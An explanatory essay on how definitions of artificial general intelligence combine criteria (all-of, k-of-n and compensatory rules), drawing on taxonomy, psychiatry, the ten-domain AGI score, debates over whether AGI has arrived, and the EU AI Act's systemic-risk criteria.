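# All-of-the-list and some-of-the-list definitions of general AI capability

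## Requiring every criterion or only enough of them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with broad ability at or above a human standard. People disagree about which human standard to use and how broad the ability must be. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks and what working conditions. People still write thresholds for AGI because an announcement that it has arrived can move a company's valuation, and a regulation or a contract can depend on the term, so somebody has to say in advance what would count.

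Whether current systems count as AGI can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed under the family that measures task performance and failed under three others. It could not be judged under the economic family without data on how much human labour the systems replace. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but some disagreement was close to guaranteed because the families measure different things.

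Many of these definitions consist of a list of criteria, each of which a system either meets or does not meet, and a rule that combines the results into one verdict. A criterion measured by a score also needs a cutoff, the score at which it counts as met. Two people can agree on the list, the cutoffs and every test result and still reach opposite verdicts if they use different rules.

### Four abilities and three systems

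Suppose the list has four abilities, each scored from 0 to 100 with a cutoff of 70. Three imaginary systems take the tests.

| System | Writing | Mathematics | Planning | Memory | All four | Any three | Average of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 74 | 72 | 71 | 73 | passes | passes | fails (72.5) |
| Birch | 90 | 88 | 85 | 10 | fails | passes | fails (68.25) |
| Cedar | 99 | 98 | 68 | 65 | fails | fails | passes (82.5) |

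"All four" is an all-of rule, under which a system must meet every criterion on the list. Only Alder does, because none of its abilities is bad, although all are unremarkable. "Any three" is a k-of-n rule, under which meeting any k of the n listed criteria is enough (here k is 3 and n is 4). Birch also qualifies under this rule, despite having almost no memory. The average is a compensatory rule, under which strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. It admits Cedar, which both other rules reject, but rejects Alder and Birch.

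Cedar missed two cutoffs by a few points, while Birch missed one by sixty. A k-of-n rule counts only how many criteria a system met, so the size of each miss doesn't affect the result. An average reflects the size of the misses but doesn't show which criteria the points came from.

The "all four" rule is stricter than "any three", since anything that passes the first must also pass the second at the same cutoffs. The average rule doesn't fit into this ranking. Alder passes "all four" but fails the average, because the average has to reach 75 while each cutoff is only 70. If the required average were 70, Alder would pass that too.

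A passing profile is a combination of met and unmet criteria that satisfies the rule. "All four" has one passing profile, and "any three" has five, because a system can meet all four criteria or miss any one of them. Under an average, knowing which criteria a system meets isn't enough to determine whether it passes. Cedar passes with two criteria met, but a system with scores of 71, 71, 10 and 10 meets the same two and fails badly.

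Birch has an uneven profile, meaning its abilities are far above the human standard in some areas and far below it in others. Real systems have had uneven profiles too. Aguilera Briones describes a 2025 proposal by thirty-three authors who tested AI models against a theory of human cognitive abilities. They found the models strong in knowledge-dense areas but critically deficient in long-term memory storage. In practice, the rules differ largely in how they classify systems like Birch.

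Someone who thinks Birch plainly isn't general, but who finds "all four" too demanding, can compromise by making one criterion core. A system must meet a core criterion but needs to meet only some of the others. If memory is core, the rule becomes "memory and any two of the other three". Birch then fails, Alder still passes, and the number of passing profiles drops from five to four.

Making one criterion compulsory rules out more combinations when the list is longer. Philosophers of religion have worked through an example while looking for a definition that includes Buddhism and Daoism but not mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Concept of Religion* counts the kinds of religion that two such definitions allow. The plain version allows one prototypical kind, five clear kinds and ten borderline ones, while the "anchored" version allows one, four and six. These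 counts match a list of five properties of which a religion must have at least three, with no property compulsory in the plain version and one compulsory in the anchored version. The compulsory property reduces the number of passing combinations from sixteen to eleven.

### Monothetic and polythetic classes

In biological taxonomy, a class is monothetic if its members all have a set of characteristics that are necessary and together sufficient for membership. Hjørland (2006), in *Monothetic / polythetic classification*, notes that this is also known as the Aristotelian definition of a class. An all-of rule produces a monothetic class, while a k-of-n rule with k smaller than n produces a polythetic one, whose members each have many of the listed features but don't all have the same ones.

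The philosopher Morton Beckner gave the standard account of such classes in 1959. It starts from a set of properties and a group of individuals, and has three conditions:

1. Each individual has a large but unspecified number of the properties.
2. Each property belongs to a large number of the individuals.
3. No property belongs to every individual.

Open Measure's *Fully Polythetic Class (Dictionary Entry)* quotes a 1994 text by Bailey, who calls a class polythetic if it satisfies the first two conditions and fully polythetic if it satisfies all three.

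Members of a fully polythetic group can still have much in common, even though no single property is shared by all of them. Hjørland reproduces an example from the computer scientist van Rijsbergen in which four individuals each have three of the properties A, B, C and D. If each lacks a different property, all four have no property in common, but any two of them share two. Under a looser rule that requires only two of the four properties, two members might share none, since one could have A and B and the other C and D.

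A k-of-n rule replaces Beckner's "large but unspecified number" with a definite one. It cannot guarantee his other two conditions, which depend on what the population happens to contain. If every AI system that passed an "any three" rule happened to be good at mathematics, the class would not be fully polythetic, even though the rule does not require mathematics. A class defined with a core criterion can never be fully polythetic, because every member meets that criterion.

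Usage of "monothetic" varies. The machine-learning paper *Attentional Meta-learners for Few-shot Polythetic Classification* (Day, Viñas and colleagues, 2021) calls a classification monothetic when at least one attribute is necessary and sufficient for membership. Read literally, that excludes a definition requiring all four abilities on a list, because no single ability is sufficient. The taxonomists' sense, in which the attributes are necessary and sufficient as a set, suits AGI definitions better.

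Virology uses both kinds of class, at different levels. All members of the family *Herpesviridae* have an envelope, an icosahedral (twenty-sided) particle and double-stranded DNA, and a virologist can place a virus in the family by checking a few such features. In 1991 the International Committee on Taxonomy of Viruses, by contrast, defined a virus species as "a polythetic class of viruses" that form a replicating lineage and occupy a particular ecological niche. Van Regenmortel and Mahy (2004) write in *Emerging Issues in Virus Taxonomy* that this definition was attractive because a virus lacking one or another typical characteristic could still belong, which matters because viruses keep evolving. They also acknowledge that species end up with hazy boundaries and that assigning a virus to one is often a matter of convenience or convention.

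The committee's code later dropped the word. Peterson (2014), in *Defining viral species*, quotes the newer wording, which defines a species as a monophyletic group (roughly, a common ancestor and its descendants) that virologists can tell from other species by "multiple criteria". Peterson complains that the species definitions virologists use in practice still seem to rest more on tradition and popular opinion than on quantitative evidence.

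### Where the idea came from

The problem predates the terms now used to describe it. Day and colleagues credit Linnaeus, the eighteenth-century founder of modern biological naming, with recognising that the natural orders of plants had no features that were shared by all the plants in an order and found in no other order.

Philosophers usually trace the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which asks what all games have in common. The passage, which *Artefacts and Family Resemblance* quotes at length, goes from board games to card games to ball games, and at each step some common features drop out and others appear. Ball games have winning and losing, for example, but a child throwing a ball at a wall does not. Wittgenstein found "a complicated network of similarities overlapping and criss-crossing" and named it family resemblance, after the way build, eye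 colour and gait recur among relatives. McGinn, in *Family Resemblance*, finds that Wittgenstein introduces the idea rather casually and does very little to explain it. This gap is serious for someone drafting a threshold, because family resemblance doesn't specify a list of features or how many of them would be enough.

Beckner's 1959 account supplied more structure, under the name "polytypic". Biologists already used that word for species with several subspecies, so the microbiologist Peter Sneath proposed "polythetic" in 1962. Sneath and Robert Sokal then carried the term into numerical taxonomy, which uses computation to group organisms by many characters at once. The anthropologist Rodney Needham brought the two lines together in a 1975 review, *Polythetic Classification: Convergence and Consequences*. According to the summary in Barden's *Discriminating Classes* (1976), Needham concluded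 that some of the basic terms of social anthropology discriminate poorly and rest on the mistaken belief that members of a class must have a common feature. The same question comes up for "literature" and "democracy", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion*, and "general intelligence" looks like another term of this type.

Hjørland reports that J. P. Sutcliffe objected to polythetic classes through the 1990s. Sutcliffe argued that if the members of a class have no property in common, then "class" and "membership" lose their meaning and there is no classification left to call polythetic. Barden had already suggested an answer, that the principle of a class need not be a feature of its members. Day and colleagues give what amounts to a mathematical reply by showing that a rule which looks polythetic in one set of features can become monothetic after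 a change of variables. For example, "x or y" becomes a condition on the single quantity x + y. In the same way, everything that passes "any three of four" has the property of meeting at least three criteria. This seems enough to make k-of-n rules coherent, but it doesn't make the shared property interesting. Any two systems that pass will have at least two of the four abilities in common, but there may be no single ability that all of them have. In that case, meeting at least three criteria may be the only thing the whole class has in common.

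### Lists in psychiatry and in AI

Psychiatry probably has the longest practical experience with k-of-n rules. Under the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder requires any five of nine symptoms. Major depression also requires five of nine, but at least one must be low mood or loss of interest, so the rule has a core criterion that can be met in two ways.

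AGI definitions now come in all three forms. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the first general AI system uses an all-of rule, requiring a single system to pass four tests, including a long Turing test and the assembly of a model car. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This is a loose k-of-n rule, since "most" puts k above half of n, but the charter doesn't list the kinds of work. The thirty-three-author proposal is compensatory. It scores ten abilities, weights them equally and adds them into one percentage, so a gain in one can offset a gap in another. Requiring a score of 100% would make it an all-of rule, because a system would need full marks on every ability.

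Whatever its form, a definition can fail the people who apply it in two separate ways. One concerns reliability, the degree to which different judges, or the same judge twice, reach the same verdict on the same case. If two evaluators read the same transcripts and only one of them decides that Birch can plan, the planning criterion is unreliable. A sound general definition doesn't prevent this. Van Regenmortel and Mahy say that the 1991 definition of a virus species did not help anyone recognise the members of any particular species, and that specialist study groups had to agree on diagnostic properties for each part of the classification.

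Validity is how well the verdict matches what the definition is meant to identify. If every evaluator passes Alder on all four abilities, yet Alder cannot do any job that needs two of them at once, the test was reliable but its verdict about generality was wrong.

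## What the threshold is for, and whether general means everything

Alder passed all four tests but still couldn't do a job that needed two of the abilities at once. How much that matters depends on what the verdict is used for. A regulator who wants safety duties in place before a system causes harm can probably accept this gap. A company that has promised a large payment when AGI arrives would feel cheated. Whoever writes the threshold therefore has to decide first what it will trigger.

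Anyone who defines general AI by a list of abilities also has to decide what "general" means. It could mean that a system needs every ability on the list, because each gap is an area in which it isn't general. Or it could mean that a system needs only enough of them, since people count as generally intelligent despite having many gaps.

### Matching a person in every domain

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), the thirty-three-author proposal mentioned earlier, is a detailed version of the first reading. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile (broad) and proficient (deep) as that of a well-educated adult. The definition is modeled on people because they are the only existing example of general intelligence. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century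 of test results by finding which tests the same people tend to do well on.

The list has ten domains worth ten points each, and each domain is divided into narrower abilities with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, gives two points for deduction, four for induction, two for theory of mind (working out what other people believe), one for planning and one for adaptation. GPT-5 scored 7, missing two of the points for induction and the one for adaptation. Graders get descriptions and examples of each task rather than a fixed set of questions, and use the best tests available at the time.

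| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

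Some sources give GPT-5's score as 58%, including *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), which re-scores the ten domains with averages that penalise weak ones. The domain scores add up to 57%, which is also the figure on Hendrycks and colleagues' project website, so 58% probably comes from an earlier version.

Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% signifies AGI, so the definition is an all-of rule at the finish line, even though the score is compensatory on the way there. If $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, the total falls short of 100 by

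$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} (10 - s_i).$$

No domain can score above 10, so none of these terms can be negative, and the sum is zero only if every term is zero.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the total falls below 100. With a total of $T$, the weakest domain can score as little as $T - 90$, or zero if that is negative. A total of 99 guarantees at least 9 points in every domain and a total of 95 guarantees at least 5, but a total of 90 guarantees nothing. Lowering the threshold to 90%, which may seem only slightly more lenient, would admit a system with no long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a system would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

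They care about every domain because strengths can hide weaknesses. A model with no lasting memory can appear to remember a whole codebase by holding it in its context window, the text it can attend to at one time. They argue that this uses a lot of computation and fails on work that requires context built up over days or weeks. Likewise, a model that can't reliably recall what it knows can use a search tool, but searching doesn't give it a memory of its own experiences. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power.

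This argument is good for abilities that depend on each other, but less convincing for those on the list that don't. For example, one point out of the hundred is for keeping a musical beat, and it's hard to see what else fails when a system can't do that.

The 100% threshold also causes a problem when applied to people. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents somebody "highly proficient" who has mastered everything the tests cover, which is more than having a college degree, so many graduates would presumably fall short. A blind lawyer would lose most or all of the points for visual processing, but nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence. A defender of the definition could reply that a target for machines needn't double as a test for people. That seems fair, but it weakens the argument for copying the human profile.

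Aguilera Briones points out a different gap. The definition leaves out autonomous action but doesn't specify whether a system that performs only when prompted is good enough. Two evaluators could agree on all ten scores and still disagree about that.

### General without being complete

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models are already generally intelligent. They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and look for real competence in each of a broad range of areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning.

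Their main reason for not requiring every ability is that no individual human has them all. An octopus can control its eight arms independently and a person can't, but that doesn't count against people's general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they reject four requirements: perfection, mastery of every cognitive task, a humanlike way of working, and performance beyond human level.

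Chen and colleagues don't set a pass mark for general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a summary and discussion on a philosophy news site, quotes them as calling any exact threshold "inevitably arbitrary". People can still tell that a human has general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at arithmetic. For cases in between, Chen and colleagues let evidence accumulate, as they think people do when judging one another. Johnson describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second, expert tier includes gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few humans make. Chen and colleagues judge that the leading models already meet the first two.

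They then go through the abilities that critics say are missing:

- **Autonomy.** Language models don't set their own goals, but an oracle that answered accurately only when asked would still be intelligent.
- **A body.** People would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and the physicist Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence.
- **Efficient learning.** A chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level plays as well as somebody who needed one.
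- **Freedom from hallucination.** People have false memories too, and often state them with confidence.

In these arguments, Chen and colleagues defend a shorter list more than a looser rule. Each argument supports removing an item from the list, but none shows that a system can be general while lacking an item that belongs there.

The ten-domain scores suggest that loosening the rule wouldn't help them much. If "almost all" meant nine domains out of ten, GPT-5 would pass only with a cutoff of 3 out of 10 or lower, because its ninth-best score is 3. Newer models may do better, but the two camps clearly disagree about which abilities count and how well a system must perform, as well as how many abilities it needs.

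Others have reached the some-of reading through different arguments. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though today's machines far exceed it. The comparison suggests that a system could be general and still mediocre at many things. It doesn't address whether a system that can't do some of those things at all would still be general.

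In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. Nothing finite could achieve every goal in every environment, so generality is a matter of degree. Humans also fail almost everywhere outside a narrow set of conditions, including in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman performance with errors that few people would make, so a single silly failure doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence.

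This is awkward for all-of rules, under which a single failed criterion disqualifies a system. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel also argue that an excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, is little evidence of ability on other kinds. A k-of-n rule whose criteria are all closely related would have that problem. And since they think any way of weighing all the possible goals and environments would be arbitrary, they would not accept any definitive threshold, strict or loose.

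### Replies to the claim that general intelligence is here

Several replies to Chen and colleagues concern the list. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noticed that they define general intelligence by what humans can do but later call requiring a body an anthropocentric bias. If some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body, the disembodied alien might be intelligent without having general intelligence as they defined it. Will Conner made a related complaint. He thinks it plausible that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in response to novel situations and pursue them adaptively. An oracle shows at most that something can be *intelligent* without doing so. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

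Hypothetical aliens and oracles can show that an ability isn't needed for intelligence, but someone drafting a threshold needs to know whether the ability is needed for what the threshold is supposed to detect.

Other critics doubt that any list of performances could be enough. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also on Daily Nous, used the old counterexample of a look-up table that could, in principle, be big enough to give the right reply to anything typed at it, though nobody would call it intelligent. He thinks it is reasonable to infer intelligence from a person's behaviour and refuse the same inference for a computer, because how the behaviour came about is relevant evidence. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that the known mechanism of a language model, statistical prediction of the next token, explains its behaviour without any appeal to understanding. *The Illusion of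 AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, in Tech Policy Press, suggests saying only that a model behaves as if it knows the law.

These arguments don't favour either rule, since a large enough look-up table would pass an all-of test as easily as a k-of-n one. They also matter less when the purpose is to assess risk, because a table that could give working instructions for a cyberattack would be dangerous whether or not it understood them.

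Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, that developers increasingly train for them, and that good scores may not hold up under modest changes in conditions. In one comparison they cite, models often matched human ratings of how reliable news sources were, but answered confidently where people held back for lack of evidence. Their account of what models can't do dates from early 2026 and needs checking against newer systems. The practical lesson for drafters of either kind of rule is to test each criterion under unfamiliar conditions.

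### Definitions that say "most"

Several AI companies use "most", which sits between the two readings. OpenAI's charter applies the word to economically valuable work. A 2025 Google DeepMind statement, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, describes AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), an earlier proposal from the same company, graded systems by the percentile of skilled adults they match. It required a "competent" AGI to reach at least the median on most cognitive tasks. It left open what proportion of tasks a system must master (where to set k) and whether some tasks should be compulsory (whether to have core criteria).

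Whether a system can do "most" kinds of work also depends on how the work is divided. Suppose a system can do five out of ten kinds, which isn't most of them. If somebody splits translation, one of the five, into three kinds according to language, the same system can do seven out of twelve and passes. Weighting work by its economic value avoids this, but the weights then change with prices, and a task that AI makes cheap could shrink as a share of the total.

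Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic value as a measure of generality, pointing out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being intelligent. They use the name "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical work, which their AGI definition leaves out. Someone planning for unemployment would want to track Replacement AI.

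### What an early or a late verdict costs

A threshold can go wrong by tripping too early or too late, and the costs are rarely equal. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a probability $p$ that a system has the property the threshold is meant to detect. A false declaration costs $E$, and a failure to declare costs $L$. Declaring is the cheaper choice on average when $pL$ is greater than $(1-p)E$, which works out as

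$$p > \frac{E}{E+L}.$$

If a late verdict does nine times as much harm as an early one, the evaluator should declare at anything above 10%, or wait for 90% if the ratio is reversed. Nobody has good numbers for $E$ and $L$ for AGI, but it's often clear which is larger.

For a safety or legal trigger, a late verdict is usually worse than an early one. An early verdict burdens a developer with unnecessary paperwork and precautions, and too many false alarms would make people ignore the trigger. A late verdict lets a dangerous system operate without the precautions. With the same list and cutoffs, an all-of rule can never trip before a k-of-n rule, which is a reason to use the k-of-n rule for a safety trigger.

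A better option may be to change the list to one of dangerous capabilities, any one of which would be enough to trigger safety duties. This is a k-of-n rule with k equal to 1, and it doesn't require deciding whether a system is general. Hendrycks and colleagues name several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including systems that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, run sophisticated cyberattacks on infrastructure or keep themselves going indefinitely. If safety duties began only at a 100% AGI score, they wouldn't apply to such a system until it also had unrelated skills, such as keeping a beat.

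With a prize, declaring success too early does more damage than declaring it too late, because the organisers may never get the money back, whereas they can pay a deserving winner late and add interest. That favours an all-of rule with demanding cutoffs. Contracts are similar when the verdict triggers something irreversible, but one party may prefer an early verdict and the other a late one, so contracts also need criteria that leave little room for argument. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. An accountant can check that, which makes it fairly reliable, and it may be a sensible measure if the contract is about dividing returns. As a measure of generality, it has the iPhone problem, since a product can earn that much without being generally capable.

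Some purposes don't need a threshold. A researcher tracking progress learns more from GPT-5's ten separate scores than from any yes or no.

### A legal list with no number attached

The European Union's AI Act has a list of criteria, but it doesn't require a model to meet all of them or a set number of them. The Act is concerned with general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which is different from AGI but presents much the same drafting problem. Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

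For that decision, the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists seven criteria:

1. the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model
2. the quality or size of the training data
3. the amount of computation used in training
4. the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
5. results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools
6. impact on the EU market through the model's reach
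7. the number of registered end-users

The Commission has to take these criteria into account, but unlike a k-of-n rule, the annex doesn't specify how many a model must meet. Nor does it say how much each one weighs. Only the sixth includes a figure, under which a high market impact is presumed once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, calls for an "overall assessment of the criteria", which leaves the Commission to judge how many are enough.

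One reason to leave the rule open is that the list covers risks that can arise separately. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research centre, separate the dangers of very capable models from those of very popular ones. A widely used model with a political bias could gradually shift public opinion even if it were far less capable than frontier models. They think reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe but is almost certainly causing harm already. An all-of rule would miss both a popular model with unremarkable capabilities and a dangerous model with few users.

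The Act's procedure favours early verdicts. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition, or of learning that its model will meet it. The developer can argue that the model is an exception, but the classification stands if the argument fails. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody reported. If it designates a model under Annex XIII, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, provided it has new reasons. An early mistake can therefore be corrected, though slowly, which is roughly what one would want where late verdicts do more harm than early ones.

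The standard also changes over time. The recital defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the European Commission can update the computing threshold so that it keeps singling out such models. The abilities of a well-educated adult, by contrast, stay about the same. A changing standard suits a regulator with limited staff, but it wouldn't work for a prize, because competitors need to know in advance what they have to do. The open-ended list has the same drawback, since a developer can't tell from Annex XIII alone whether the Commission will designate its model.

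### Who chooses the list

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that definitions of AGI are presented as technical but depend partly on social and political choices. Deciding which abilities count as intelligence means deciding what is worth building and whose abilities matter, and they want more people to take part in that decision.

Hendrycks and colleagues make several such choices in their ten-domain list. They leave out physical skill, use examples specific to English, and acknowledge that the tests aren't culturally neutral and that other weightings would be reasonable. They also choose a well-educated adult as the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why the standard shouldn't be apes, which presumably have general intelligence even though they can't spell.

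A drafter probably can't answer this objection by finding a more scientific list, because science can show which abilities tend to occur together in people but not which of them should matter for a law or a prize.

Stating a threshold's purpose makes it easier to criticise the choice of abilities on the list. Musical rhythm, for example, is easy to justify in a comparison with the full range of human abilities but hard to justify in a safety trigger. Stating the purpose doesn't settle who gets to set it, and the developers, regulators and workers affected by a verdict are unlikely to agree on that.

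## Choosing the criteria, with lessons from numerical taxonomy

In the late 1950s Peter Sneath, the microbiologist who later proposed the word "polythetic", wanted to know how many species there were in *Chromobacterium*, a poorly known genus of bacteria. Sneath (1986), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls reading up on the theory of classification and finding very little logic in it. He couldn't work out how much each attribute of an organism should count, until he decided that they should all count equally.

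Anyone writing a list of criteria for AGI has to decide how much weight to give each one. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted theirs equally, as Sneath did in numerical taxonomy, by assigning ten points to each of their ten domains. Biologists argued over equal weighting for decades, so most of the objections to it are already well known.

### How the method works

Sneath teamed up with Robert Sokal, who was using computers to classify bees. They described their method, numerical taxonomy, in *Principles of Numerical Taxonomy* (1963), and reworked it in *Numerical Taxonomy* (1973). It has five steps:

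1. Record as many characters (observable attributes) as possible for each organism.
2. Give every character the same weight.
3. Calculate a similarity score for each pair of organisms.
4. Join the most similar organisms into clusters, then join the clusters, until everything is on one tree.
5. Cut the tree at a chosen level of similarity. Each branch below the cut is a group.

Aldenderfer and Blashfield (1984) call the 1963 book the major stimulus for developing clustering methods, which are used in the fourth step.

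Here are four imaginary bacteria and six characters.

| Bacterium | Purple pigment | Swims | Grows at 37°C | Ferments glucose | Digests gelatin | Forms spores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Q | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| R | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| S | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The simplest similarity score is the share of characters on which two organisms agree, counting a character that both lack as an agreement. P and Q agree on five of the six characters (83%), R and S on four (67%), and P and R on two (33%). Q agrees with R on one and with S on one (17% each), and P and S agree on none.

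P and Q therefore join first, at 83%, followed by R and S at 67%. A common way to compare two clusters is to average the similarities of all pairs with one member in each cluster. Those similarities are 33%, 0%, 17% and 17%, so the two clusters join at 17%. A cut at 50% gives two groups, P with Q and R with S.

A biologist who defined the groups by purple pigment alone would put P with R and Q with S. Q matches P in everything except colour, but it would be grouped with S, a bacterium it resembles only in not being purple. Sneath and Sokal avoided single-feature definitions because such definitions misplace an organism that is unusual in the defining feature, however typical it is otherwise.

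The pigment definition wrongly excludes Q from P's group and wrongly admits R. Requiring all five of P's features would keep R out, but it would still exclude Q. Requiring any four of the five admits P and Q and rejects the others. AGI definitions that rely on one measure, such as profit, are open to both errors. An all-of list removes most of the risk of admitting something like R, but each added criterion is another chance to exclude something like Q.

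### Equal weights on an unequal list

Critics of numerical taxonomy replied that choosing characters is itself a way of weighting them. Leaving a character out gives it a weight of zero, and recording it in three slightly different ways gives it a weight of three.

Suppose somebody studies the pigment closely and records five characters that all depend on it, such as the colour of the colonies and the colour of the liquid they grow in. The table now has ten characters. P agrees with R on six and with Q on only five, and Q agrees with S on five. The tree groups P with R and Q with S, the same result as classifying by pigment alone, even though every character has the same weight.

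Sneath and Sokal proposed leaving out characters that follow logically from others. They kept characters that merely tend to occur together, because those correlations are the evidence that a group exists. Sneath's argument for equal weights also depends on keeping correlated characters. He thought a character seems important because it goes along with many others. If those others are also on the list, they already give it influence, and extra weight would count it again. Using many characters also limits the effect of any single bad choice. One odd character moves a similarity score by 17 points out of 100 with six characters but by less than 2 with sixty.

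AGI lists are much shorter, so the choice of items has more effect. Hendrycks and colleagues started from a theory of human abilities that has gone through several versions. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one version has sixteen broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones. The ten that remain don't match the ten domains on their list, which has no separate domain for specialised knowledge and two for long-term memory.

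Another score based on the same theory leaves memory out of its measure of generality. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives a model 0, 0.5 or 1 in each of several areas, including fluid, visual and verbal reasoning, and averages its scores in the cognitive areas. It covers memory and speed in a separate evaluation of how well the model's performance matches people's. A system with no lasting memory could therefore get a perfect cognitive generality score on this measure and lose at least ten points on the other, although both are based on the same theory and weight their items equally.

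Double counting is also easy to find in the ten-domain results. GPT-4 could not process images or sound, so it scored zero for both visual and auditory processing. It also lost the eight points, out of ten for working memory, that cover remembering sounds, images and combinations of the two. Together these account for 28 of the 73 points it missed, before counting the speed tests that need images or sound. Both limitations were real, but a reader who saw three very low scores might think GPT-4 had three separate problems.

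Another objection to equal weights is that some abilities matter more than others. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls equal weighting "a strong claim that all abilities matter equally". A slow system can still learn and reason over time, but one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. Sneath could have answered that the loss of memory would show up in many other characters. That answer works less well for a list of ten domains chosen to be distinct. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics but zero for long-term memory storage.

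Reynolds proposes weighting each ability partly by how closely it is tied to general intelligence in people, and partly by whether other abilities rely on it. In an illustrative version, reasoning gets 14%, speed gets 6%, and memory storage and retrieval get 7% each. These weights raise GPT-5's overall score from 57% under equal weights to about 64%. The increase is odd for a proposal motivated by the seriousness of missing memory, and it happens partly because storage, where GPT-5 scored zero, counts for less than it did under equal weights. Reynolds presents the numbers as a starting point and recommends publishing the equally weighted score alongside them, which at least lets readers see how much the weights matter.

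### Splitting long-term memory in two

Dividing long-term memory into storage and retrieval can change a verdict under a k-of-n rule, just as dividing translation by language did under a rule that said "most". Suppose a list has nine abilities, including long-term memory, and the rule requires any seven. An imaginary system called Elm has long-term memory but lacks three of the other abilities, so it has six. Another, called Fir, lacks long-term memory and one other ability, so it has seven. The drafter then replaces long-term memory with two criteria, storage and retrieval. Elm meets both, which raises its total to seven, while Fir's total stays at seven because it meets neither.

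| System | Met before the split | Any seven | All nine | Met after the split | Any seven | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 6 of 9 | fails | fails | 7 of 10 | passes | fails |
| Fir | 7 of 9 | passes | fails | 7 of 10 | passes | fails |

Elm now passes, although its abilities haven't changed. Writing the rule as a percentage doesn't help, because Elm would fail a 70% requirement before the split (67%) and meet it afterwards (70%). Elm and Fir used to differ by one criterion and are now tied, so no value of k can admit Fir and reject Elm, as the original rule did. The drafter could restore the old verdicts by counting storage and retrieval as half a criterion each.

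Splitting the memory criterion in two doesn't change the all-of verdicts when systems always meet both halves or neither. A system that met the original criterion meets both new ones, and a system that failed it fails both.

Splitting a criterion in two can also change the all-of verdict if a system can do well on one half and badly on the other. Suppose the single memory criterion was the average of storage and retrieval, with a cutoff of 5 out of 10. A system with 10 for retrieval and 0 for storage would meet it. If storage and retrieval were separate criteria, the same system would fail storage and therefore the whole list. This kind of split is useful because it shows a gap that the average hid. GPT-5's memory scores were uneven in this way.

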